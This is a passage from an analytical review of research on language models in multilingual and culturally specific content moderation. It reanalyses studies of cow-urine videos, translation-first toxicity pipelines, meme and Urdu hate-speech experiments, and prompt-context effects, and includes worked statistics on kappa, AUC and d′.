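| Traditional terms | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Scientific terms | 61% | 53% | 52% |

Khan and colleagues averaged each figure over transcripts, which is why the F1 score for scientific terms can be lower than both precision and recall. GPT-4o missed almost half of the terms the annotator had marked, a poor result by most standards, though Khan and colleagues consider the results good enough for an exploratory study. However, these errors probably do not explain the gap between promoters and debunkers. To produce a fourfold gap where none existed, GPT-4o would have had to be several times worse at finding traditional terms in debunking videos or list far more spurious ones in promoting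 videos.

The two rows give little support to the argument about culture. GPT-4o did slightly better on words such as *sanjeevani* than on words such as "arthritis", but it should have done worse if its main weakness were ignorance of Indian tradition. A difference of a few points means little with about ten transcripts and one annotator, but there is no sign that traditional terms were especially difficult for the model. Some of the errors may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the annotator's list, so a model could lose credit for choosing a longer or shorter phrase.

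Recognising *amrit* as a traditional word is also much easier than telling whether the speaker means it seriously, so GPT-4o could have scored 100% on this task and still taken every joke literally.

### Friendly and formal prompts

The evidence about prompts comes from a different task, in which Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to find intensifiers, words such as "very" or "completely" that strengthen a claim. One version of the prompt was formal. The other greeted the model by name, added "please" to the instructions and ended with thanks. Each version had a zero-shot form, which gave no examples, and a form that the study calls few-shot.

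The table shows how many different intensifiers each model listed.

| | Zero-shot, formal | Zero-shot, friendly | Few-shot, formal | Few-shot, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 45 | 35 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

The paper's text misdescribes some of these counts, for example by calling Gemini's rise from 21 to 45 a marginal decrease. In the table, the friendly prompt lengthened Gemini's lists and shortened those of the other two models in both settings. Some of the changes were large, which fits other evidence that superficial changes in wording can alter a model's output.

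But the changes are hard to interpret. Nobody compiled a correct list of intensifiers, so Gemini's list of 45 could be more complete than its list of 21 or could just include more mistakes. The table gives only one count for each combination, so it doesn't show how much a list would change if the same prompt ran twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 might differ simply because one tends to write longer answers.

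The few-shot condition was also unusual. Few-shot prompts normally pair each example text with the right answer. Here the researchers gave the model five transcripts without answers, asked it to analyse them, and then gave it the full set. This tests whether a practice round changes the output, but not whether good examples with answers would improve it.

All of the prompts described the videos, including the six debunking videos, as discussing "misinformation about gomutra" and asked how each intensifier contributed to the misinformation. If a doctor said that cow urine was "completely" useless against cancer, the prompt asked the model to explain how "completely" supported the false claim. A model that followed these instructions would have mischaracterized the debunking videos even if it understood them.

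Most importantly, we can learn little about culture from intensifiers. The task was to find ordinary English adverbs, and in the translated transcripts GPT-4 had chosen those adverbs. Knowing what *amrit* means would not help much, so failing at the task is not a sign of missing cultural knowledge.

### Why the kappa values are negative

Khan and colleagues also compared which words ended up on the lists, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

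κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge flags a word. If both judges flag 70% of words at random, they will both flag 49% and both skip 9%, so they will agree 58% of the time.

The study reports a kappa of −0.431 between formal and friendly prompts and −0.452 between zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Khan and colleagues conclude that tone and examples led the models to identify systematically different words. But the way they built the comparison made negative values almost inevitable.

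They started with the words that at least one model had flagged under at least one prompt. Every prompt was either formal or friendly, so the list excluded any word that no model had flagged under either kind. The invented counts below show the effect for a list of 100 words.

| | Flagged under friendly prompts | Not flagged under friendly prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under formal prompts | 40 | 30 |
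| Not flagged under formal prompts | 30 | 0 |

The two kinds of prompt agree on 40 of the 100 words, so observed agreement is 0.40. Each flags 70 words, so chance agreement is 0.58, as above. Kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or −0.43, almost the same as the study's value.

More generally, let *a* be the number of words flagged under both kinds of prompt, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers flagged under only one. When no word is in the fourth cell,

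κ = −2*bc* ÷ [*b*(*a* + *b*) + *c*(*a* + *c*)]

This kappa can never be greater than zero. It equals zero only when one list contains all of the other, and it is undefined when the lists are identical because chance agreement is then 1. The same reasoning applies to zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

The missing words make a large difference to kappa. Suppose the transcripts contained another 200 adverbs that a judge could reasonably have considered, and the models skipped all of them under both kinds of prompt. Observed agreement in the invented example would rise to 0.80 and chance agreement to 0.64, giving a kappa of +0.44. Agreement would then look moderate, even though the models' answers were the same.

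The reported values are compatible with substantial overlap. If the formal and friendly lists were equally long, −0.431 would mean that 57% of the words on each list also appeared on the other. For zero-shot and few-shot prompts, the figure would be 55%. This overlap is far from complete, but it hardly shows that a friendly greeting makes a model look for different things.

The comparisons between models have a milder form of the same problem. Kappa was −0.256 for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, −0.006 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 0.214 for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Positive values are possible because two models can both skip a word that the third flags, but the number of such words depends on the third model. DeepSeek's short lists contained few words that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had both skipped, and that pair has the lowest kappa. Gemini's lists were mostly much longer, and the pair without Gemini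 has the highest kappa. The ranking may therefore partly reflect list length.

### Fourteen tactics in 100 videos

In *Dharma, Data and Deception*, Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the transcripts of 100 cow-urine videos and had them tag passages in which a speaker used any of 14 persuasive tactics defined in the prompt. The tactics included appeals to tradition or religion, claims that a remedy works, and rebuttals. The table shows how often the models applied five of the tags.

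| Tags per 100 words | Promoting | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the remedy works | 0.655 | 0.211 |
| Appeal to tradition or religion | 0.394 | 0.277 |
| Scientific jargon | 0.409 | 0.181 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.331 | 0.443 |
| Denial or rebuttal | 0.045 | 0.215 |

The paper's text lists jargon as a typical tactic of debunkers, but its table shows that promoters used it more than twice as often. Similarly, the abstract associates promoters with social proof (the suggestion that many people already use the remedy), but this tactic was about twice as frequent in debunking videos.

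Promoters appealed to tradition only 1.4 times as often as debunkers, while the 30-video study found a fourfold gap in traditional terms. The smaller gap is better evidence that both sides draw on tradition. Debunkers may do so without many Sanskrit terms, for example by saying that their own grandmothers never drank cow urine. But when debunkers quoted a seller's claim, the model may sometimes have mistagged it as their own appeal to tradition.

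The table also weakens the prediction that models will confuse the two sides. In debunking videos, the models on average tagged rebuttals almost five times as often as in promoting videos, and tagged claims that the remedy is effective only a third as often. The models did not have to say which side a video took, but someone who saw only their tags could probably guess the stance of many videos.

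People then checked some of the tags. The paper gives the number as 2,471, but the figures in its tables add up to about 2,945. The checkers accepted 95.5% of the tags for tradition or religion, 96.8% of those for claims that the remedy works and 79.2% of those for rebuttal. Munir and colleagues attribute the difference to how explicit each tactic is. A speaker who praises ancient wisdom usually names it, whereas a rebuttal may depend on sarcasm or the structure of the whole argument.

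This is the best support in either study for the concern that moderation could remove debunkers' content, because a model has to recognise a rebuttal to leave it up. But the human checkers also had trouble with rebuttals, agreeing on only 68.6% of those tags, compared with 94.6% for tradition or religion. If two people checked each tag, these figures imply that both rejected only about 5% of the rebuttal tags. In nearly all the other rejections, one checker accepted the tag and the other did not. Some apparent model errors may therefore come from contested labels or a vague definition.

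### What the acceptance rates leave out

The checkers judged only the tags that the models had proposed, so the acceptance rate estimates precision, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, and does not measure recall. If a debunker praised cow urine in a mocking tone and no model tagged this as a rebuttal, the checkers had no rebuttal tag to judge, and the omission did not affect the acceptance rate. The paper's discussion says that models tend to miss sarcastic and implied persuasion. That may be right, but it is an impression from reading the transcripts, because the study did not count what the models missed.

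The differences between the models give a rough idea of recall. GPT-5 applied an average of 19.9 tags per transcript and GPT-4o only 3.3. Checkers accepted 91% of GPT-5's tags and 90% of GPT-4o's, which works out to about 18 acceptable tags per transcript for GPT-5 and 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's recall therefore cannot have been much above one sixth. This estimate assumes that the checked tags were typical, that GPT-5 did not tag the same thing repeatedly, and that the checkers did not simply accept whatever looked reasonable.

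GPT-4o also produced the term densities in the 30-video study. Finding terms is a different task from finding tactics, but its low recall in that study (56% and 53%) suggests a similar tendency to list only the more obvious cases. The limits of one cautious model are not necessarily the limits of language models in general, especially since newer models have replaced all of those in both studies.

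The sixfold difference does not seem to come mainly from cultural knowledge. For scientific jargon, the most active model applied almost 11 times as many tags as the least active one. For appeals to tradition or religion, the ratio was less than three, and only anecdotes varied less between models. If the models differed widely in their knowledge of Indian tradition, we would expect tag counts for tradition to be among those that varied most.

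### Does the conclusion about prompts follow?

Khan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot add cultural competence through prompts alone. Their experiment does not test this. It varied the tone of the prompts and added a practice round, but no prompt explained what *amrit* means, how Ayurveda uses cow urine or why a debunker might borrow a seller's language. According to the introduction, the prompts would also vary in vocabulary, with some using traditional terms such as "Sanjivani" and others using scientific terms. That would have been closer to a test of cultural framing, but the published results about prompts cover only tone and examples. Adding "please" and "thank you" is unlikely to teach a model about Hinduism, so the failure of a friendly tone is very weak evidence about prompts that add information.

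The study also can't separate the effects of a model's lack of cultural knowledge from the effects of meaning lost in translation. The models received English translations of the Hindi and Urdu transcripts, along with English instructions. Khan and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest that later work use untranslated transcripts and prompts in Indian languages. The transcripts also leave out the speaker's face and tone of voice, which may convey most of a joke.

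Finally, the claim that models mistake debunkers for promoters is a prediction. Khan and colleagues state it firmly in places, writing that models "systematically misread" such inversions, though elsewhere they call their findings preliminary and suited to generating hypotheses. No model in the study classified a video as promoting or debunking, or as acceptable or unacceptable. The prediction is reasonable, given the errors that Gligorić and colleagues found with English counter-speech, but it still needs to be tested in this setting.

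The 100-video study points towards a different view of prompts. Its prompt defined each tactic and asked the model to act as an expert in analysing rhetoric, and people accepted nearly all of the resulting tags for tradition and religion. The study had no comparison prompt, so we can't know how much the definitions helped. But Munir and colleagues, in a paper dated one day after the other, recommend culturally informed prompts along with more diverse training data and human review. The two conclusions are compatible if the first depends mostly on the word "alone", but that would make it a fairly modest claim.

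### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could test models directly by having them moderate the videos. They could collect 200 debunking and 200 promoting videos in Hindi, and match the two groups on how many traditional terms they contain, so that a model could not succeed by counting those terms. The debunkers should include people who reject the claims bluntly, people who quote sellers and people who play a reverent character throughout. Several informed viewers, including practising Hindus, Ayurvedic practitioners and doctors, would apply a written health policy to each video. The researchers would report separately on the videos on which these viewers disagreed.

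Each model would then judge one video at a time under the same policy, with four versions of the prompt:

- the policy by itself
- the policy in a friendly tone
- the policy with a page of irrelevant facts about India
- the policy with a page of relevant facts, such as the traditional names for cow urine, the ways in which debunkers borrow them and what the patents cover

The irrelevant page tests whether a longer prompt changes the verdicts regardless of content. Someone who has not seen the test videos should write the relevant page, since otherwise it could reveal the answers. Every version would run several times on both the Hindi transcript and an English translation, and ideally on the video itself.

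The main result would be the share of debunking videos that each model wrongly flags, reported alongside its recall on promoting videos. If adding the relevant facts cut wrongful flags from 30% to 10% without reducing recall, the claim about prompts would be wrong for this debate. If the relevant facts helped no more than the irrelevant ones, the claim would have real support, particularly if a model trained on similar local videos did much better. An improvement only with the Hindi transcripts would suggest that translation had caused the errors, and an improvement only with the full video would suggest that the transcripts lacked the necessary cues. Current models might also make few errors even when given only the policy, and the prediction about debunkers would then be wrong.

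With 200 debunking videos, a measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The original-language transcripts that Khan and colleagues say they are releasing could be used for a pilot, but only six are of debunking videos. A model that judged all six correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 39%.

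## Experiments that translate posts before judging them

Translation into English has clearly helped small classifiers that perform poorly in the original language. Results are mixed when the same language model judges both the original and the translation, and two studies found that translation worsened results in every language they tested. No published study appears to have reported separate post-translation scores for sacred vocabulary, coded insults or cultural inversion, so the critics' main worry remains largely untested.

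### Twenty-seven pipelines in 17 languages

The best evidence for translation comes from *Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025), a study from Meta and two universities. It uses ten public datasets in 17 languages, in which human annotators had marked posts as toxic or harmless. Some of the datasets cover hate speech and others any abusive language, but the study treats both as toxicity.

Each pipeline in this study is a classifier, with or without a translator in front of it. Pairing five translation systems with four classifiers that accept English gives 20 pipelines that translate. Seven classifiers accept at least one of the other languages directly. All the classifiers are small models trained on labelled comments.

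Bell and colleagues compared the pipelines by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall (also called the true positive rate, or TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold for flagging changes:

AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

AUC is also the probability that a random toxic post scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three toxic posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.2. The toxic post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Researchers can easily compare systems by AUC without choosing a threshold, but a platform has to choose one, and it can't work out from AUC how many harmless posts it will then remove.

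The table gives the best AUC for each kind of pipeline in eight of the languages. A matched classifier is one trained on data from the same source as the test data.

| Language | Unmatched classifier | Matched classifier | Translation, then English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
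| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | none | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | none | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | none | 0.44 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It also beat the matched classifiers in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish) and equalled them to two decimal places in French and Italian. Platforms have no matched classifier for most languages, so the comparison with unmatched classifiers is usually the relevant one.

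However, four of the 13 wins mean little, because both pipelines scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation did not win. Each Indian language had more than 5,000 test posts, so chance can't explain these scores. The labels may be reversed, or they may measure something that the classifiers don't. Without these six languages, translation wins in nine of ten, with an average gain of about 0.1. Excluding them strengthens the result for translation but leaves the study with no usable evidence on any Indian language.

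The comparison also favours translation because Bell and colleagues chose the best of up to 20 translating pipelines by their scores on the test itself, while in Thai, for example, only one classifier could read the posts directly. Choosing the best of many systems this way tends to overstate the winner's performance. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same classifier with and without it, so the selection can't fully explain translation's advantage.

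### Who gains from translation

Bell and colleagues found that translation, the usual remedy for scarce data, helped more in languages with more text on the web and in those with better translations. They warn that it could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. The pattern makes sense because translation systems also need data. But it may partly reflect faulty tests, since the seven languages with the least web text in the study are Amharic and the six with scores below 0.5.

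How much translation helps also depends on how well the model handles the original language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested this on a related task, fact-checking. Translating the material into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18% to 51% in Romanian and from 25% to 64% in Greek. A Qwen model, which had started higher in both languages, gained only 8 points in Romanian and 4 in Greek. Llama still did much better on material originally in English (80%), so translation closed only part of the gap.

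Translation also lets a developer maintain one English classifier instead of dozens. *X-Guard* (2025) presents a guard model that identifies the language of a text, translates it into English and judges the translation. The model performed competitively with the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B across several languages.

### Translators that refuse

A language model with safety training may refuse to translate an abusive post. The classifier then receives the refusal instead of a translation, and will probably score the post as harmless. The most abusive posts may be the most likely to be missed this way.

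Bell and colleagues reduced refusals in every language by giving Llama 3.1 8B further training on translation examples. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly the better-resourced ones. An automatic detector counted the refusals, but it was unreliable in some languages. Human checkers found that only 40% of the Levantine Arabic outputs it had flagged were real refusals. In the samples they checked, the retrained model had translated every post.

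How often a model refuses to translate posts seems to depend a good deal on the prompt. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of translation requests when the prompt included guidelines, possibly because they told it to preserve profanity. *CultureGuard* uses Google Translate, partly because Google Translate does not refuse. A platform that prefers a language model could send refused posts to a reviewer, since a refusal is a hint that the post is abusive.

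### The missing comparison with a strong model

Bell and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge posts itself. It did slightly better on translations than on originals overall, and better in six of seven low-resource languages. A small English classifier given the same translations did better than Llama in six of the seven.

These results are weak evidence against using language models as judges. The low-resource group is probably the same seven languages as before, and the tests for six of them are suspect. The comparison uses accuracy, which is a poor measure when toxic posts are rare. Llama 3.1 8B was also a small model even when it was tested.

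GPT-4o was the translator in the best translating pipeline for nine of the 17 languages. A platform that can afford to have GPT-4o translate every post could have it judge the original instead, but the study did not test that option. The results support translation over a small multilingual classifier, but they don't show that it beats a strong language model that judges the original post directly.

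### Memes with translated captions

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* comes closer to that comparison, because the same models judged both the original and the translated captions. The researchers tested seven general models that can read images on memes from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish datasets. They used Google Translate to translate each caption into each of the other languages. Every model scored highest on the original captions, including both the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the much weaker InstructBLIP.

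In one Arabic meme, a person arguing with a partner makes a complaint that translates literally as "You made me hate girls". In Arabic it is a harmless exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating". A model that has learned to flag "hate" next to the name of a group will probably flag the translation, which would be a false positive. Most of the critics' examples concern the opposite error, in which translation hides harm.

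The researchers translated only the captions and left any words inside the pictures in the original language, which a careful platform would not do. A model could therefore receive an English caption with Arabic text in the picture, and this mismatch may have confused it. But if the model could read the Arabic, it had information that a fully translated meme would lack.

Lost meaning may not explain the whole drop either. Native speakers gave a perfect score for meaning to German captions translated into English, yet the paper reports lower F1 scores for translated captions in all cases. The German scores are also very imprecise. The error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other models are consistent with a test set of only 11 hateful and 8 harmless memes, so one changed verdict could move a score noticeably.

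### Prompts in the local language

The study also translated the prompt. Each model judged the original memes with instructions in English or in the language of the meme. In a second version of each prompt, the model also saw one example per label, which two native speakers had chosen as typical of local memes. The table shows average F1 scores across the six languages.

| Model | English, no examples | Local, no examples | English, with examples | Local, with examples |
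|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CogVLM2 (English) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

According to the paper's abstract, both local-language prompts and examples significantly improve detection. The table supports this for examples but not for language alone. Without examples, switching to the local language lowered the average for five of the seven models and barely changed it for Gemini. Adding examples to local-language prompts helped all seven.

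GPT-4o-mini had the most striking failure among the better models. On Arabic memes, its F1 score fell from 0.66 with English instructions to 0.32 with Arabic ones. It wrongly flagged 57% of harmless memes, up from 22%, although it missed fewer hateful ones (7%, down from 14%). The researchers think that Arabic instructions made the model too sensitive to particular Arabic words. With examples added, it flagged 10% of harmless memes and its F1 score rose to 0.72, but it then missed 36% of hateful ones.

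The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The F1 score here averages the scores for hateful and harmless memes, and 13% of the memes in the Arabic dataset are hateful. With that mix, the published error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.46 for Arabic instructions, not the reported 0.32. Even a fall to 0.46 is large, and it shows that using the local language doesn't by itself make a model interpret local culture better.

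### Slurs that become compliments

Translation can also hurt moderation of text-only posts. In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) had GPT-3.5 look for hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people in three sets of posts, first in the original and then in English translations made by GPT-3.5 itself.

| Language | F1, original | F1, translated | Recall, original | Recall, translated |
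|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mixed English and Tamil | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

After translation, F1 fell modestly, but recall fell more, especially in Italian and Tamil, meaning the model missed more of the hateful posts. Training GPT-3.5 on labelled posts raised its scores on both the original and translated versions, but it still scored higher on the originals. In Italian, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.10.

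Native speakers looked at some of the errors. In mixed English and Tamil, "9" can be a coded word for a transgender person, but GPT-3.5 translated a taunt containing it as "you are a 9 out of 10". It also translated a southern Italian slur for gay men as "a rich man". After such a translation, the classifier can't distinguish the slur from an ordinary compliment or description, as the argument about merged posts predicts.

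In one post, an Italian writer used an obscene oath about the Madonna, a common way to express rage. GPT-3.5 translated it word for word and then wrongly labelled it as hate against LGBTQIA+ people. The native speaker translated it as an English curse.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and it did both the translating and the judging, so its weaknesses could add up. Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, found that commercial software, Google Translate, also softened strong Spanish insults, for example by turning a phrase that means "son of a bitch" into "jerk". They linked about 20% of 126 misjudged Spanish tweets to translation problems. But they did not compare verdicts on translated and original tweets, so we can't tell from their figure whether translation did more harm than good.

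### Urdu posts that get two verdicts

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) tested whether a model gives the same verdict on an Urdu post and on its English translation. Five models labelled about 4,500 posts as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts, under instructions not to soften them, and labelled its own translations.

| Model | Label changed | Harm seen only in the translation | All other changes |
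|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The middle figure, which Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the "missed-in-Urdu" rate, covers posts that the model labelled as normal in Urdu but as hate or offensive in English. If those posts are harmful, this is an argument for translating, because the model flagged them only in English.

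But the researchers calculated this rate by treating the model's verdict on the translation as correct. They did not use the datasets' human labels to decide which verdict was right. A "missed" post may be real abuse that the model overlooked in Urdu, or a harmless post that became harsher in English, like the Arabic complaint about girls. The rate also leaves out hateful posts that the model labels as normal in both versions, because they count as consistent.

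The last column is larger than the "missed" column for every model. It combines changes between "hate" and "offensive" with cases in which the model found harm in the Urdu but not in the English. The paper reports that many posts fell into the second group for Llama and Qwen but gives no separate rate for it, so we can't tell whether translation reveals more harm than it hides.

Some of the changes in verdict probably have little to do with Urdu. The researchers also translated 125 posts with two independent systems, Google's translator and the open model NLLB-200, and had the three larger models judge each version. Verdicts on the Urdu original differed from those on Google's translation in 12% to 15% of cases, and from those on NLLB-200's translation in 19% to 25%. Verdicts on the two translations differed from each other in 14% to 23% of cases, so two English wordings of the same post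 can get different verdicts about as often as the Urdu and the English do. The study's English control set could not measure this sensitivity to wording, because its posts had no translation and so scored 0% by construction.

The pooled figures also combine posts in different scripts. Two of the five datasets use Latin letters, and one of those mixes Urdu with English, although the paper describes all five as being in Urdu script. Labels changed least often in the two Latin-letter datasets, so the rates for posts in Urdu script alone should be higher than those in the table.

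Human labels would help, but they would need checking too. More than a quarter of the Urdu posts (1,216) were labelled as hate by annotators but as normal by all five models. Nobody has reviewed these posts systematically. One early example defended a religious minority, so some of the others may also be counter-speech that annotators mistook for hate.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of baseline probably explains most of the conflict. Bell and colleagues mainly compared translation with small classifiers trained on other kinds of data. The meme study and Chan and colleagues compared it with the same language model reading the original. Translation should help most when the model reading the text is weak and the translator is good. The fact-checking results fit this explanation, as does the small gain for Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The meme study fits it less well, since even its weak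 models lost accuracy after translation, perhaps because the translated text didn't match the pictures.

Whether translation helps also depends on the language. Even in Bell and colleagues' study, translation did worse than an off-the-shelf classifier in Arabic, one of the languages in the meme study. A gain in Ukrainian may therefore not carry over to Levantine Arabic.

The experiments also differ in the material they translate. Direct abuse often survives translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that its translation systems for 1,600 languages largely preserved how toxic a text was, although it tested for toxicity that translation added, not toxicity that it removed. Memes depend more on jokes, allusions and dialect. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite *Better to Ask in English* (2024) in support of translating first, but that study tested whether models could identify topics and judge whether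 one sentence follows from another, and such tasks may be a poor guide to moderation.

Finally, an average can hide a loss on a small group of posts. If toxic posts fall into several types, the overall AUC is the average of the AUC for each type, weighted by its share of toxic posts:

AUC = Σ share of type × AUC for type

Bell and colleagues' results and the critics' examples could both be right. Suppose that 95% of toxic posts are plain insults and 5% are coded ones, and that translation raises AUC from 0.78 to 0.90 on the plain insults but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.40 on the coded ones. Overall AUC would rise from 0.776 to 0.875. The platform would see a clear improvement, even though its system would now do worse than guessing on coded insults.

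### Coded speech after translation

Researchers would have to score culturally specific posts separately, before and after translation, to find out whether this happens. The studies above offer only examples, such as the Tamil "9" and the Italian oath, and none is a clear case of cultural inversion.

The closest result to a separate score comes from a test without translation. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian hate speech, sorts implicit hate by how the writer conveys it. Cultural and historical references make up 48% of the implicit hate. A version of Llama 3 that the researchers trained for the task had F1 scores, out of 100, of 2 on cultural and historical references, 4 on sarcasm and figurative language, and 5 on other indirect hate. These scores are all so low that their order means little, but they show that a model can fail on coded speech even when it reads the original, so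 translation is not the only obstacle.

Other models do better on different kinds of coded language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether models could spot it in Chinese online reviews, where writers often replace words with others that sound similar. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.78, while two smaller models scored 0.56 and 0.46. The reviews were not necessarily harmful, but the stronger models could evidently use clues in the original Chinese.

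A literal translation can destroy those clues. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) cites a Chinese sentence that literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but stands for a similar-sounding insult, "This idiot has gone crazy". The study's models worked from the original Chinese and still missed many disguised insults, with F1 scores below 0.68.

*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) studied a coded style of Chinese internet slang and found that every model translated disguised toxic posts less well than safe ones. Models translated sound-based puns better when they recognised them as puns. A platform that tests its translator only on ordinary posts could therefore overestimate how well the translator handles disguised abuse.

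*From Words to Worlds* (2026) found that standard quality scores often fail to reflect whether a translation is culturally correct. It describes an error called neutralization, in which a translation keeps the general meaning but replaces a culturally specific expression with a generic one. Translating *amrit* as "a healthy drink" would be an example. Bell and colleagues measured translation quality with an automatic score of this general kind, so their finding that better translation brings larger gains may not hold for sacred or coded language.

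*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method in which people help prepare the examples for a translation prompt, so that harmful expressions in Singapore's colloquial English survive translation. The researchers warn that toxicity that is implicit or depends on context may still disappear.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to start. Researchers could translate the ParsHate posts, have current models judge the originals and the translations, and compare recall for each type of implicit hate. To measure false positives, they would also need harmless posts with the same historical and religious references. Testing cultural inversion would require new data that pairs reverent parodies with the sincere posts they imitate.

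## Experiments that change the prompt

Adding labelled examples or facts about the post to a prompt can improve moderation considerably. Written rules help with some distinctions but hardly at all with others, and naming a country or community has unpredictable effects. Prompting can therefore supply some cultural grounding, but it is least able to do so for rules whose application depends on who is speaking.

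### Five things a prompt can add

| What the change adds | Example for a video about cow urine |
|---|---|
| Manner | "You are a careful moderator", or a polite tone |
| A rule | "Mocking a false health claim is allowed" |
| Examples | Five promoting and five debunking videos, with the right verdicts |
| A community | "Judge this as a viewer in Uttar Pradesh would" |
| A fact about the post | "The speaker is a doctor known for debunking" |

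Changing the manner of a prompt gives the model no new information about the post or the policy, so the friendly-tone test by Khan and colleagues provides little evidence about the other four kinds of prompt change. Many experiments also make several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

A new prompt can raise recall just by making a model readier to flag everything. Signal detection theory offers a way to check for this:

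d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. If a model goes from catching 60% of toxic comments and flagging 10% of harmless ones to catching 70% and flagging 16%, its d′ stays at about 1.5. It flags more comments but is no better at telling toxic ones from harmless ones. The measure assumes that the model's scores for toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, so small differences in d′ mean little.

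### Describing the video

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tested how adding facts about a post to the prompt affects toxicity detection. They collected 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments on 15 YouTube and TikTok videos and labelled each comment as toxic or not. Four models judged every comment twice, once without background and once with a short description of the video and the people in it. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

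| Model | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% → 79% | 15.1% → 21.2% | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% → 69% | 3.9% → 4.8% | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% → 79% | 9.0% → 13.8% | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% → 63% | 3.8% → 7.5% | 1.8 → 1.8 |

Recall rose by about 14 points on average, slightly more than the 12 points in the paper's abstract. The description helped three of the models separate toxic comments from harmless ones, but Claude seems mostly to have become more likely to flag comments in general.

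About half of the test comments were toxic, which makes the extra false positives look less serious than they would be where toxic comments are rarer. If only 5% of comments were toxic, then in every 1,000 comments the description would help Gemini catch about 9 more toxic ones but also make it wrongly flag about 46 more harmless ones. GPT-4.1 would catch 5 or 6 more and wrongly flag about 9 more, which many platforms would probably accept.

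The two researchers labelled the comments themselves and knew the videos, so the description gave the models information that the labellers already had. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of missing context, but the context was not especially cultural, since knowing who appears in a video would help with comments in any language. Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to consider regional slang, sarcasm and cultural context, and with that instruction but no description, GPT-4.1 still missed 42% of the toxic comments. The study also did not test a description of a different video, which would show how much of the change came from adding any text.

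### A written exception for reclaimed slurs

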